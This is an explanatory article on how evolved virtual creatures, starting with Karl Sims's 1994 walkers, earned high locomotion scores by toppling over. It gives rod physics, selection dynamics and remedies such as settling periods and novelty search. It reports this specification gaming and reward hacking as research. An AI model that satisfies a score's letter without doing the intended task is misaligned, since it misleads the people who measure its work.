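# Loopholes in how evolved creatures are scored for walking and jumping

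## How is a simulated creature scored for moving?

Evolved virtual creatures are jointed bodies in a physics simulation whose shape and movement are bred by a program instead of designed by a person. The work began in computer animation in 1994, and robotics researchers have since taken it up. For a task such as walking, swimming or jumping, the program lets each creature move for a few seconds, scores it with a single number (for example, the distance covered or the height reached), discards the low scorers and breeds from the rest. The scores rise over dozens of generations, but they can rise without any walking or jumping, because a body that topples over or unfolds also changes position, which counts toward a score based on position.

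The fitness function is the rule that turns a creature's behavior into a number. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories about evolution experiments with unexpected results, compares it to the judgment of a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. But the breeder looks at the horses, while the researcher writes a formula once and a program applies it to every creature. For a legged robot, the formula might be the distance it walks before it falls. The formula stands in for what the researcher has in mind, and nothing in the procedure checks that the two match.

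### One generation in Sims's system

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, built the system that later researchers copied and extended. His four-minute film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) showed creatures made of blocks swimming, walking, jumping and competing for a green cube. The same cycle produced all of them, and for walking it runs as follows.

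Scoring starts with a genotype, the coded instructions for one creature. In Sims's system the genotype is a graph. Each node describes a rectangular block, including its dimensions and the type of joint that attaches it, and each connection gives the position, angle and scale at which one block attaches to another. A program builds the body by starting at one node and following the connections, adding a block at each. A node can connect to itself, which makes a chain of similar segments, or connect twice to another node, which makes a pair of limbs, so a few nodes can describe a fairly elaborate animal. The program generated the starting genotypes at random or, in a few cases, took them from an earlier run.

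The same genotype also encodes the controller. Sensors detect joint angles and contact with the ground. A network of small computing units combines these signals or generates its own rhythms, and sends its output to the effectors, simulated muscles that apply force at the joints. Most of the network is inside the blocks, so a creature with four copies of a leg also has four copies of the circuit that drives a leg.

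Before the trial, the program gives a zero to any creature with too many parts or with overlapping blocks that can't be separated. It places the others in a simulated world with gravity and a flat floor with friction. As the trial runs, the controller reads the sensors and sets the effector forces, and the simulator calculates how those forces, gravity, friction and collisions move every block. A trial lasts about ten seconds of simulated time, with one to five steps for every thirtieth of a second, or 300 to 1,500 steps in total.

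The program then gave the creature a fitness value. For walking, this was its speed, ignoring vertical motion. Sims used "walking" loosely, for any way of moving on land. To save computing time, the program cut short the trial of any creature that was not moving at all or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation.

Sims typically used a population of 300 creatures. Each generation, 60 survived and their offspring replaced the other 240. Of these offspring, 40% had one parent and the rest combined the graphs of two, with random mutations. Survivors produced offspring in proportion to their fitness scores, regardless of how they had achieved those scores. Sims ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took around three hours on a 32-processor machine.

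A run of 100 generations of 300 creatures involves up to 30,000 trials, or about 83 hours of simulated movement. Sims considered having a person rate every trial by eye, but decided that this would take too much patience. During each run, creatures were selected only by their numerical score, and Sims looked at the best ones after it ended.

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine. They kept the population of 300, the one-fifth survival rate and the 50 to 100 generations, and ran trials of 10 to 50 seconds. They changed the breeding rule so that the program drew two creatures at a time and picked the higher scorer as a parent nine times in ten, which meant the size of the winning margin no longer mattered. Creatures still found ways to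 score well without the movement Taylor and Massey had hoped for. This suggests the problem does not depend on Sims's software or on how he allocated offspring.

### The quantities behind the score

A creature made of a dozen moving blocks has no single position, so a program that measures distance has to pick a point. The usual choice is the center of mass, the average position of the body's mass, in which heavy parts count for more than light ones. For blocks with masses m₁, m₂ and so on at positions x₁, x₂ and so on, it lies at

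(m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …).

Taylor and Massey used a creature's center of mass to score its movement in most of their runs. This is a sensible choice, but the center of mass can move when only part of the creature does. If a creature consists of a 3-kilogram block with a 1-kilogram block one meter to the right, its center of mass is 25 centimeters from the heavy block, possibly in empty air. If friction holds the heavy block in place while the light one swings to the other side, the center of mass travels half a meter even though the creature hasn't gone anywhere.

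Net displacement is the straight-line distance between where the chosen point starts and where it ends. A creature that walks five meters out and five meters back has a net displacement of zero. Dividing net displacement by the length of the trial gives an average velocity. Lehman and colleagues report a similar measure for Sims's first walkers, average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. A creature that moves three meters in ten seconds scores 0.3 meters per second, whether it walks steadily or lurches three meters in the first second and then lies still.

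The energy for a lurch can come from height. A raised body has potential energy equal to its mass times the strength of gravity times its height, or mgh. A 10-kilogram body with its center of mass one meter up has about 98 joules relative to the floor. In a fall, this energy turns into motion without any muscular effort. OpenStax's *Gravitational Potential Energy* works through the case of a person dropping to the floor, whose energy of motion on landing equals the mgh of the drop. A walking creature has to power its movement with its effectors, but a tall one starts the trial with energy it did no work to gain, because the program placed its mass at that height.

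### Why it matters that the body evolves too

Before Sims, several groups had used optimization to find controllers for hand-designed two-dimensional stick figures. Because the figure's height was fixed, every candidate that started from the same pose had the same initial potential energy. Some might fall forward more effectively than others, but selection could not increase the energy they started with.

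Sims put the dimensions of every block into the genotype. A mutation can therefore lengthen a leg as easily as it can change the timing of a kick, and the program keeps either change if it raises the score. The cap on the number of parts and the limits on each dimension restrict a creature's size, but within those limits selection can act on height and shape as much as on motion.

A creature's size also affects its score. Sims limited each effector's strength in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks it joins, much as in real muscle, while mass is proportional to volume. Doubling every length in a body therefore multiplies its mass by eight but its strength limit by only four. Its potential energy rises sixteenfold, because eight times the mass stands twice as high. Per kilogram, the larger body has half the strength and twice the energy available from a fall, so growing can raise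 a creature's score even where it makes walking harder.

Fixing the body would prevent this, but researchers have reasons to let it evolve. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) trained a controller for each of the 1,305,840 workable robots that fit in a 3-by-3 grid of soft cells. The fitness function rewarded progress toward a target. A robot that never moved got −5, and one that arrived on the last time step got about +1. They also evolved bodies and controllers together in the same space. In some cases, the evolved pair outperformed the best result they got by optimizing a controller for the same body from scratch. They suggest that a controller passed down through a series of different bodies may escape dead ends that trap a controller tied to one body.

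The method also has a serious weakness, which gives the paper its title. It often discarded promising new bodies before their controllers had adapted to them, and it sometimes stalled one mutation away from a better body. Still, three decades after Sims, researchers continue to evolve bodies and controllers together for forward progress. A height limit of three cells leaves little room for very tall creatures, so it may be a simple way to prevent some scoring loopholes while keeping most of the freedom in body design.

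### Loopholes in the measurement and errors in the simulator

A creature can score high without the wanted behavior because the measurement has a loophole or because the simulator has an error. With a loophole, the physics is right but the score is misleading. In the standard example, Sims's first walkers evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over as a real column would and scored for the speed of the fall.

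A simulator error gives the creature energy that has no physical source. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, describe an example from Sims's simulated swimmers. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which computes a body part's next position by assuming that its current velocity stays constant for the whole time step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors accumulated during fast movement. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at speeds no real swimmer of that build could reach.

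A weight bouncing on a spring shows why the twitching had to be quick. A real spring would add no energy, but under Euler's method the weight's energy grows at every step by a factor of 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and Δt is the time step. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a weight oscillating at ω = 1, or about once every six seconds, gains roughly 1 percent in energy over a simulated second. At ω = 10 it gains 1 percent at every step, and after one second it has 2.7 times the energy it started with.

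Sims's published system used a more accurate method of integration. That kind of fix doesn't solve the problem with the walkers, which would still have fallen over.

AI researchers have two terms that cover both problems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, the number a system is trained to increase. In an evolutionary run, the fitness value serves as the reward. Specification gaming is defined as behavior that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). Many writers use the terms interchangeably.

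Dharna and colleagues also distinguish a flawed reward, which needs a new scoring rule, from a flawed environment, which needs repair. They call the boundary fuzzy because the scoring rule and the environment together define the task. Sims's walkers are a borderline case. He stopped the falling by letting each body come to rest before scoring began, which changed the trial but not the formula for speed.

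Falling is a measurement loophole, the kind covered from here on, because the fall itself was simulated correctly. All its energy came from the creature's starting height. One way to tell a measurement loophole from a simulator error is to imagine building the same body and testing it on a real floor with the same stopwatch and tape measure. The toppling column would earn its score again, but the twitching swimmer would not do so in a real pool.

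## How did creatures pass as walkers by falling over?

Two accounts, from 1994 and 2018, describe how Sims's first walkers earned their scores by toppling, and the later one is much more detailed.

### What Sims wrote and what he later helped to tell

Sims's 1994 paper covers the problem in two sentences. He wrote that on land it can be necessary to prevent creatures from reaching high velocities by "simply falling over", and that he did this by letting each body settle before scoring began. He phrased the point as advice and described none of the creatures that fell, but he had probably seen it happen, since few people would add a settling period to prevent a trick they had never seen. The walkers he did describe shuffled, hobbled, crawled like inchworms, hopped, or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air.

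Lehman and colleagues report that the falling began when Sims first tried to evolve movement on land. He scored creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, hoping for limbs or snakelike motions. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over when the trial started. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving forward for longer. The collection includes pictures of one such creature standing, then falling and rolling, with a link to a video.

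Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories by writing to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Everyone responsible for a chosen submission became a co-author. Sims is one of them, so the story presumably came from him or at least had his approval, but it is a recollection published 24 years after the event. It agrees with the 1994 paper on every point they share: the land environment, speed as the score, the falling and the settling period. The tall, rigid bodies and the somersaults appear only in the later account.

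Neither account includes any measurements of the fallers, so their heights and speeds are unknown. It is also unknown how many runs they took over, how many generations this required, or what made them fall. A body could have leaned slightly from the start, or its effectors could have pushed it.

### The contest over a cube

Tall creatures also fell over in another of Sims's experiments, and people who retell the story sometimes merge the two. In that experiment, creatures competed to get control of a cube before their opponents did. Some evolved to be exceptionally tall and fell onto the cube before the opponent could reach it, so Sims made taller creatures start farther back. *The Power of Simulation*, a 1999 discussion of Sims's film and papers by the literary scholar Hayles, mentions tall creatures falling only in these contests.

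In the forum thread *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, a commenter quotes Sims's 1994 sentence about walking, then adds from memory that the winners grew very tall and fell "towards the target". But the walking test had no target; that detail belongs to the cube contest.

The mix-up matters because the two tricks need different fixes. In the contest, a tall creature gained from its reach, and moving the starting line back cancels that advantage. In the walking test, the program measured how far a creature moved from its own starting point, so moving the line would not have helped.

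In *Genetic Robots*, which is separate from Sims's work, a programmer recounts scoring evolved robots on how well they got from one side of a room to the other and getting "one tall stick that fell over". The programmer then rewarded robots for touching one wall and then the other as quickly as possible, and got a very wide robot that collapsed against the right wall and then the left. It is unclear from the account which part of the robot had to cross the room in the original test. If any part counted, a stick as tall as the room is wide could cross it in a single fall, because its top lands a full body length from its foot. The stick's center of mass would travel only half as far.

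### How a rod topples

Nobody published the measurements of Sims's fallers, so an estimate of what a fall can score has to start from a simplified body. The simplest is a thin, uniform rod of length L standing on one end. The scores and heights below are calculated for this rod under Earth's gravity.

The rod's center of mass is at its midpoint, directly above the foot at the start. If the foot stays where it is, the rod ends up flat on the floor with its center of mass L/2 to one side. Over a trial of T seconds, this gives a mean speed of

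L / (2T).

In a ten-second trial, a 2-meter rod scores 0.1 meters per second and a 10-meter rod scores 0.5.

The fall takes up only part of the trial. Cufaro Petroni (2021) points out in *The falling pencil* that a perfectly upright rod at rest would never fall, so it needs a slight lean or a nudge. Cross (2006), in *The fall and bounce of pencils and other elongated objects*, calculated that a 20-centimeter pencil leaning one degree from the vertical takes about 0.6 seconds to fall. The time grows with the square root of the height and does not depend on the mass. With the same lean, a 2-meter rod therefore lands after about 1.9 seconds and a 10-meter rod after about 4.3. Even a 2-meter rod leaning by only a tenth of a degree lands after 2.8 seconds, then lies still for the rest of the ten-second trial.

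During the fall itself, the rod moves much faster than its average score suggests. Its speed follows from the energy it releases. When the rod has tilted by an angle θ from the vertical, its center of mass has dropped from L/2 to (L/2) cos θ, so a rod of mass m has released

mg(L/2)(1 − cos θ)

of potential energy. All of this goes into rotation around the foot. A rod turning about its end at ω radians per second has a rotational energy of ½(mL²/3)ω². Setting the two energies equal gives

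ω² = 3g(1 − cos θ) / L.

The center of mass moves along a circle of radius L/2, so its speed is ωL/2. Only part of that speed is horizontal. Multiplying by cos θ gives the horizontal part:

v = ½ √(3gL) × cos θ × √(1 − cos θ).

Early in the fall, this is small because the rod has hardly begun to turn. Near the end it is small again, because the center of mass is heading almost straight down. The peak comes where cos²θ (1 − cos θ) is largest, which is at cos θ = 2/3, a tilt of about 48 degrees. At that moment,

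v = ⅓ √(gL).

For a 2-meter rod, this is about 1.5 meters per second, or 15 times its average over a ten-second trial.

The horizontal speed peaks at that angle because of the forces on the foot. Cufaro Petroni shows that the floor has to push the foot forward until cos θ reaches 2/3, at a tilt of 48 degrees, and backward from then on. This push is the only horizontal force on the rod, so the center of mass gains horizontal speed up to that tilt and loses it afterward. If the foot stays in place throughout, the horizontal speed is zero when the rod lands.

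Cross puts the top walking speed of most adults at about 3.1 meters per second, because at higher speeds the body leaves the ground and walking becomes running. A falling 9-meter rod briefly reaches that speed, but it scores 0.45 meters per second over a ten-second trial.

A fall is also an inefficient way to move forward, but a score based on speed doesn't penalize inefficiency. The forward motion of a falling rod never accounts for more than one-ninth of the energy the rod had at the start. For a 10-kilogram, 2-meter rod, that is at most 11 of 98 joules.

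The mass m cancels out of the formulas for speed and distance. A heavier rod has more energy to release but also more mass to move, so it moves no faster or farther unless it is also taller.

The score also depends on how the body's mass is distributed. When a body falls by pivoting on a fixed foot, its center of mass moves sideways by a distance equal to its starting height above the foot. That distance is half the body's height for a uniform rod and almost the full height for a pole with nearly all its mass at the top. A 2-meter top-heavy pole therefore scores close to 0.2 meters per second. Evolution can raise a falling creature's score by lengthening its body or moving mass upward.

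### When the foot slips

A creature's foot is not hinged to the floor, so it may slide. This depends on the coefficient of friction, which is the strongest sideways grip the surface can provide divided by the force pressing the foot onto it. For a uniform rod released from nearly upright, Cross found a threshold of 0.371. Below it, the foot slips backward during the fall, away from the side where the rod will land. Above it, the foot holds until the floor's sideways push on it has reversed, then slides forward.

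Cufaro Petroni found the same threshold and also calculated where the rod lands. In an example with a coefficient of about 0.23, the foot slips backward early, and the center of mass lands between 0.37L and 0.42L from its starting point, depending on the friction while the foot slides. On a frictionless table with a small step behind the foot, the foot can slide only forward, and the center of mass lands at 0.56L. Without the step, nothing pushes the rod sideways, so its center of mass falls straight down and the rod scores zero.

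Real rods slip in much the same way. In *Experiments with a falling rod*, Oliveira (2016) released thin rods with one end resting on a horizontal surface. When friction was low, that end slipped first one way and then the other.

The L/2 estimate is therefore accurate to within about a quarter when there is some friction or a step, which is close enough to compare fallers with crawlers. Sims's land environment had friction, but neither account gives its strength.

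### Height, time and tumbling

The formula L/(2T) puts no upper limit on the score. Doubling the rod's height doubles the score, even if the rod has no controller.

In a ten-second trial, the formula stops working above a certain height because taller rods take longer to fall. A rod about 53 meters tall that starts with a one-degree lean takes the full ten seconds to fall. The best possible score from that lean is roughly 2.7 meters per second, for a rod just under 60 meters tall. The program's limits on body size would probably keep creatures much shorter than this, although neither account gives the maximum height.

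A longer trial lowers the score of a creature that falls over, because it falls once and then stops moving. In a 50-second trial, the longest that Taylor and Massey ran, a 2-meter rod would average 0.02 meters per second, a fifth of its ten-second score. A creature that crawls steadily has the same average speed in both trials.

Movement after the landing raises the score again. A rod that still has horizontal speed when it hits the floor can slide. Cross notes that sliding can make up a significant part of a pencil's total displacement, and that one or both ends usually bounce as well. Without a bounce, the gain is modest. A rod whose foot slid forward late in the fall lands with a horizontal speed of at most ⅓√(gL). Friction with a coefficient of μ then stops it within L/(18μ), which is a ninth of the rod's length at μ = 0.5.

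A somersault can triple the distance gained by falling. If the rod lands and then flips over its far end to rest on the other side, its center of mass moves forward by another full length L, in addition to the original L/2. A 2-meter body would then score 0.3 meters per second instead of 0.1.

A rigid, uniform rod can't fall over and somersault unaided, because it would have to lift its center of mass back to the height it fell from, and it loses energy when it hits the floor. So the creatures that somersaulted must have had a different shape or used their effectors to add energy at the right moment. Lehman and colleagues do not explain which. If the effectors helped, these creatures were powering some of their own movement, though they were still not walking.

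### How tall a faller must be to beat a crawler

A crawler that moves at a steady speed v covers a distance of vT in the trial, while a falling rod covers L/2. The two tie when

L = 2vT.

To tie with a crawler, a rod's height must be twice the distance the crawler covers. The table gives this height for crawlers of various speeds.

| Crawler's speed | Rod height for a tie, 10-second trial | Rod height for a tie, 50-second trial |
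|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 1 m | 5 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 2 m | 10 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 6 m | 30 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 10 m | 50 m |
| 1 m/s | 20 m | 100 m |

In a ten-second trial, a creature that drags itself along at 5 centimeters per second loses to any falling rod taller than a meter. To match a walker moving at 1 meter per second, the rod would have to be about 20 meters tall, the height of a six-story building. A creature that also does one full somersault needs only a third of that height, about 6.7 meters. In a simple fall, a pole with nearly all its mass at the top needs only about half the height of a uniform rod to get the same score.

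Scoring average speed already puts falling creatures at a disadvantage. If the program had scored the highest horizontal speed reached at any moment, the rod would have needed a height of only 9v²/g to tie with a creature crawling at speed v. For a crawler moving at 0.5 meters per second, that height is 23 centimeters, compared with 10 meters under the ten-second average.

Fallers still did well in Sims's early runs under that average, which suggests roughly how slow their rivals were. If the fallers were much like uniform rods and did not tumble, their rivals were covering less than half a faller's height in ten seconds. Fallers that were top-heavy or somersaulted would have beaten somewhat faster rivals.

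## Why does evolution find a fall before a gait?

Falling can outscore only slow rivals, but nearly all rivals are slow at the start of a run, so a column that topples one meter is far ahead. Sims began with random bodies and random controllers. His program needed 60 survivors, so if fewer creatures than that in the starting population scored above zero, it generated another batch to replace the failures.

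Mutation also produces a faller more easily than a walker. Evolution makes small random changes and keeps those that raise the score, so which behavior it finds first depends on how many changes a behavior needs and whether each change raises the score on its own.

### Few changes for a fall, several for a gait

Sims's program mutated each dimension of a block by adding a random amount scaled to its current value, so long blocks changed by more than short ones. Suppose a typical mutation changes a length by 10 percent. Eight upward mutations would more than double a rod's height. A toppling rod's score is proportional to its height, so each of these mutations would raise the score by about 10 percent, and selection could keep all eight.

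Some mutations add height faster. When a node connects to itself to make a chain of segments, a single number sets how many times the segment repeats, and raising it by one adds a whole segment. A single mutation can also make a connection rigid, because one of the seven joint types Sims allowed doesn't move. A stack of blocks with rigid joints is a column, which can fall without any controller.

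A gait needs more than a fall does. At least one joint has to bend in a useful direction. The controller has to produce a repeating signal, and that signal has to reach an effector strongly enough to move the limb. Only two of the 23 functions that Sims allowed for the controller's computing units are oscillators, although a feedback loop can also generate a rhythm. The leg also has to grip the floor harder on its backward stroke, because with the same grip in both directions it would push the body forward and then pull it back again.

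Most of these features don't raise a creature's score on their own. Suppose, as an invented example, that a random creature has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of three independent features right. In a population of 300, about 30 creatures would have any given feature, but only one creature in 1,000 would have all three, so the population would probably have no such creature. The argument depends mainly on how much rarer the full combination is than any one feature.

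Taylor and Massey biased their system toward gaits by making oscillators more likely than other units, both in the starting population and when a mutation added a unit. They also replaced Sims's direct forces with actuators that turn a joint toward a target angle, and early experiments indicated that useful movements then evolved much faster. This suggests control was a bottleneck, at least in their system.

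Evolution is more likely to find a fall first, but some gaits are simple. Sims's creature that rocked forward by wagging a limb may have needed little more than one moving joint and one rhythm. Crude movers like this could appear in the first generations alongside creatures that fall, though they would still lose if they were slow.

### How quickly one faller takes over

Sims's program allotted offspring to survivors in proportion to their scores. Suppose one of the 60 survivors topples and scores 0.1 meters per second, while the other 59 twitch and average 0.01. Of the 240 offspring, the faller gets about 35 and each of the others gets three or four. If all 35 inherit the fall, the next group of survivors contains 36 fallers, which produce about 225 of the next 240 offspring. One generation later, every survivor is a faller.

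A real takeover would be slower, because mutation and mixing with a second parent would spoil the fall in some offspring. But a fall could take over without Sims's proportional rule. Taylor and Massey drew two creatures and usually picked the higher scorer. Under that rule, the best creature in a population of 300 would have only one or two offspring as the first parent. It would also survive unchanged into the next generation, as the top fifth always did. If its descendants all fell and outscored everything else, they would make up more than 90 percent of the population after about eight generations, in runs that lasted 50 to 100.

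A gait therefore has to appear early and move fast, or it has to evolve from the descendants of a faller.

### Getting stuck

A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, though better solutions exist elsewhere. A short creature that scores by falling can still improve by growing taller, so it reaches a local optimum only at the program's size limit. By then the population may consist of tall, stiff columns, which are hard to evolve into walkers.

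Evolution might get past falling through columns that fall first and then crawl, and the somersaulting creatures in Sims's early runs did keep moving after they landed. But a first attempt at crawling would add very little distance. If a 2-meter column lands after three seconds and then crawls at 2 centimeters per second, it adds 14 centimeters in the remaining seven seconds to the one meter it gained by falling. Making the column 14 percent taller adds the same distance with no other change. The joint needed for crawling might also make the column buckle before it topples, which could lose more distance than the crawling adds. Each increase in size also leaves the effectors weaker relative to the body's weight.

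Taylor and Massey saw populations get stuck on tricks other than falling. Some swimmers gave one push and coasted to a halt, and some folded bodies scored by unfolding. When such creatures won the early generations, the population often couldn't easily reach sustained movement through mutation.

Taylor and Massey give no counts, only phrases such as "many cases" and "fairly frequently". A count might have been hard to interpret anyway, because they often inspected a run after a few generations and continued it only if the creatures looked interesting or unusual. Some runs that were stuck on a dull trick may have ended before anyone could see whether they would recover.

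They also don't report any fallers. One possible reason is that their program discarded any creature whose controller had no connection to its actuators, assuming without a trial that it could not move. That rule would have removed a plain column before it could topple, but not a column with one useless connection. They also spent less time on crawlers than on swimmers. The impasse they describe is good evidence that an early trick can trap a population, but only indirect evidence about falling.

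### Keeping other bodies in the population

Some remedies keep the measurement but change which creatures breed. The simplest is to start again. Sims noticed that a population often became nearly uniform, while separate runs produced different ways of moving, so he ran many evolutions. If four runs in five got stuck, ten independent runs would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one that didn't. Restarting helps little when a trick is so easy that almost every run finds it.

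Another option is to divide the population into islands that breed separately and exchange only a few creatures, so that a faller on one island can't immediately crowd out a slow crawler on another. Taylor and Massey tried this kind of incomplete mixing, but not enough to say how well it worked. It would probably only delay a faller's takeover, because each island can discover falling independently, and a faller that migrates still outscores the slow crawlers on its new island.

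In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested a more direct remedy. They used a later rebuild of Sims's system that already grouped similar genotypes into species to preserve variety. In preliminary runs, the population still typically converged on one body, so they added novelty search, which rewards a creature for being different from others.

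They described each body by its height, mass and number of active joints, with heights from zero to 1.5 meters. A creature's novelty was its average distance from its 15 nearest neighbors in this space of body types:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₅) / 15,

where each d is the squared distance to one neighbor. A tall, light body in a population of short, heavy ones gets a high novelty score even if it never moves.

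Fitness was the distance a creature traveled. Under global competition, the program compared that distance across the whole population. Under local competition, it counted how many of a creature's 15 nearest neighbors had traveled less far, so tall bodies competed mainly with other tall bodies. The program treated novelty and performance as separate goals and favored creatures that no other creature beat on every goal. All four versions of the experiment also rewarded genotypes with an uncommon number of parts. Each version had 15 runs of 500 generations, with 1,000 creatures per generation. That made about 500,000 trials per run, compared with at most 30,000 in a typical run by Sims.

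| What the program rewarded | Distance of the best creature | Variety of bodies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | Middle | Lowest |
| Novelty alone | Lowest | Highest, tied |
| Novelty and global competition | Highest | Middle |
| Novelty and local competition | Middle | Highest, tied |

Novelty with global competition produced creatures that traveled farther than those selected for distance alone. This is probably because selection for distance alone got stuck, while the reward for unusual bodies helped the search move on. But runs with global competition still generally ended with a single body plan. Local competition produced creatures that traveled somewhat less far, but it made the best use of the full range of bodies. A typical run ended with worm-like crawlers, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers in the same population.

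Local competition would probably keep the fall as one type among many. A tall faller could no longer displace a short crawler, and only another tall creature that traveled farther could displace the faller. The novelty score would also reward tall bodies whether they walked or toppled. One of the creatures Lehman and Stanley show is a very tall hopper, so height did not rule out real locomotion. But they note that it is difficult to make a very tall, very light creature that moves well, and among such bodies a fall might remain the best option. Their measures don't separate falls from gaits. A researcher could look through the final population and discard a faller, which is much easier than recovering a crawler that died out in the fifth generation.

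Rewarding unusual behavior instead of unusual bodies has had mixed results. In *Solving deceptive tasks in robot body-brain co-evolution by searching for behavioral novelty*, Krčah (2010) evolved robot bodies and controllers together on two tasks. Novelty search clearly outperformed selection by fitness when robots had to get around a barrier and the fitness function was misleading. It had no advantage in swimming, where the range of possible behaviors was large and unconstrained. Walking on an open floor seems closer to the swimming task. If the program recorded only where a creature ended up, toppling north and toppling east would count as two different behaviors. Krčah's doctoral thesis, *Evolution and Learning of Virtual Robots* (2016), likewise limits the benefit to "certain problems".

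Mertan and Cheney more recently used their complete map of small soft robots to test whether variety improves the best creature. They ran three algorithms 100 times each. MAP-Elites, which maintains variety by keeping the best robot for each combination of active and passive cells, found a near-optimal body in 22 runs, compared with 17 for an algorithm that protects younger lineages from older ones. The final scores of the two were statistically indistinguishable. In 38 of its 100 runs, MAP-Elites ended on a body that was not a local optimum when each body was scored with a well-trained controller.

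### Giving new bodies time to learn

Those 38 runs got stuck because the program scored each new body using a controller adapted to an older one. Mertan and Cheney found that body mutations lowered scores more than the new bodies' potential warranted. When they gave the program each body's estimated potential, so that it could search over bodies without adapting a controller to each one, it consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations.

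A falling column has a similar advantage. If it grows by 10 percent, its score rises at once because it has no timing to disrupt. A walker whose leg grows by 10 percent may stumble until its controller adapts. Mertan and Cheney compare the resulting dynamics to a first-mover advantage in business, because bodies that win early accumulate better controllers and then beat newcomers that have more potential. A faller would keep its lead simply because it needs no controller.

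Their third algorithm reduced the selection pressure on newly mutated bodies to give them time to adapt. It found a near-optimal body in only 13 of 100 runs, although one of the 13 was the best of the whole experiment. *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025) attributes stagnation partly to the need to learn a new controller for every body, so it trains one controller on millions of bodies before evolution begins. Evolution then changes the bodies while further training adjusts the shared controller to the current population.

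A third approach is to train each body's controller for longer before scoring it. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, studied how much training is enough for soft robots on a 5-by-5 grid. They described a robot's score after C rounds of training as

score = A × tanh(αC / 3,000),

where A is the best score the body can reach and α is how quickly it gets there. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off. Among 250 high-performing robots, the two quantities were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. When training stopped early, selection favored fast learners over bodies with more potential, and the final designs were less varied.

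Song and colleagues do not discuss falling, but a faller would be an extreme case of a fast learner because it gets its full score with no training. By their formula, a walker with α = 2 that could eventually score twice as much would overtake the faller after about 820 rounds. A program that trains each controller for 500 rounds would therefore keep the faller, while one that allows 1,000 would keep the walker.

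Full training takes a lot of computation, so AdaControl extends it only when the survivors are learning noticeably faster than the population as a whole. This method matched the results of 3,000 rounds per robot with 65 to 81 percent less training. On two of the three tasks tested, it also produced a wider variety of good designs than full training did.

Longer training can reveal a good walker that a short test would miss, but it doesn't lower the score for falling. If a body can walk at most half the distance the column covers by toppling, it will lose no matter how long its controller trains.

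## Does letting the body settle first close the loophole?

A column that has already fallen when scoring starts gains no score from its height. Before scoring walkers, Sims's program let each body settle under gravity, with no friction and the effectors off, until the height of its center of mass reached a stable minimum. The program then turned on friction and the effectors and began measuring speed.

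Lehman and colleagues describe the settling period as time for a creature to release the potential energy in its initial stance. Once a thin column is lying flat, it has almost none left, so it can score only by moving itself.

The center of mass has to settle at a stable minimum height before scoring begins, because bodies bounce. On impact, the center of mass stops sinking and starts to rise, and a program that began scoring at that moment would reward the creature for falling again after the bounce.

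Sims did not publish how long his creatures took to settle, but a thin column falls quickly. On a floor without friction, a 2-meter rod leaning by one degree falls in about 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds if its foot stays in place. The sliding rod falls faster because it turns around its middle, and a rod resists this only a quarter as much as turning around its end. Settling such a rod would add about a tenth to the computation needed for a ten-second trial.

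### Why Sims turned friction off

Without friction, a flat floor can't push a body sideways. The body's joints can't move its center of mass sideways either, because its blocks exert equal and opposite forces on each other. A body released at rest can topple, fold or bounce, but its center of mass stays on the same vertical line.

An early creature in Framsticks, a Polish system for evolving creatures made of sticks, shows the same principle. Its *First videos*, which date from 1997 onward, include a crawler that became a jumper when a mutation changed one weight in its neural network. It jumped without getting anywhere because its sticks had no friction. In the next video the sticks have friction, and the creature can push itself along.

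Keeping the center of mass in place matters only if the program measures distance from where the body stood before it settled. Turning friction off has another benefit, which applies wherever the measurement starts: friction can hold a body up. Take two equal legs joined at the top by a loose hinge, like an upside-down V, with each leg at an angle α from the vertical. Each leg has weight W and length L, and the floor pushes up on each foot with a force W. Around the hinge, the floor's push and the leg's own weight have a combined turning effect of ½WL sin α, which spreads the feet apart. A friction force F at the foot resists with a turning effect of FL cos α. The V stands if

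F = ½W tan α,

so the coefficient of friction must be at least ½ tan α. With a coefficient of 0.5, the V stays up even when each leg leans 45 degrees. If friction were on during settling, this body would still be standing when scoring began, and a small kick could then bring it down in a useful direction. Without friction, its feet slide apart and it collapses before the trial.

However, removing friction doesn't loosen the joints. Rigid joints stay rigid, and Sims gave the other joint types limits, with springs that pushed a joint back when it went past them. So a body that stands because its joints are stiff will remain standing.

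### The contest over a cube

Sims took a further precaution in his contests, where two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. The program took each creature's final distance, d₁ or d₂, from the center of the cube to the nearest point on the creature's surface. The first creature's score was

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂),

and the second creature's score used the same formula with the distances swapped. Scores ranged from 0 to 2, and the two always added up to 2. A creature could gain by approaching the cube or by keeping its opponent away. If both were touching the cube, the program favored the one that surrounded it more.

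A creature can earn a high score under this rule by falling onto the cube. Suppose both creatures start 2 meters from the center, and one topples so that its nearest point ends up 0.3 meters away while the other doesn't move. The one that falls scores 1 + 1.7/2.3, or about 1.74, and its opponent gets 0.26. Height also helps more here than in the walking test, because the score depends on where the tip of a toppling pole lands rather than on its center of mass.

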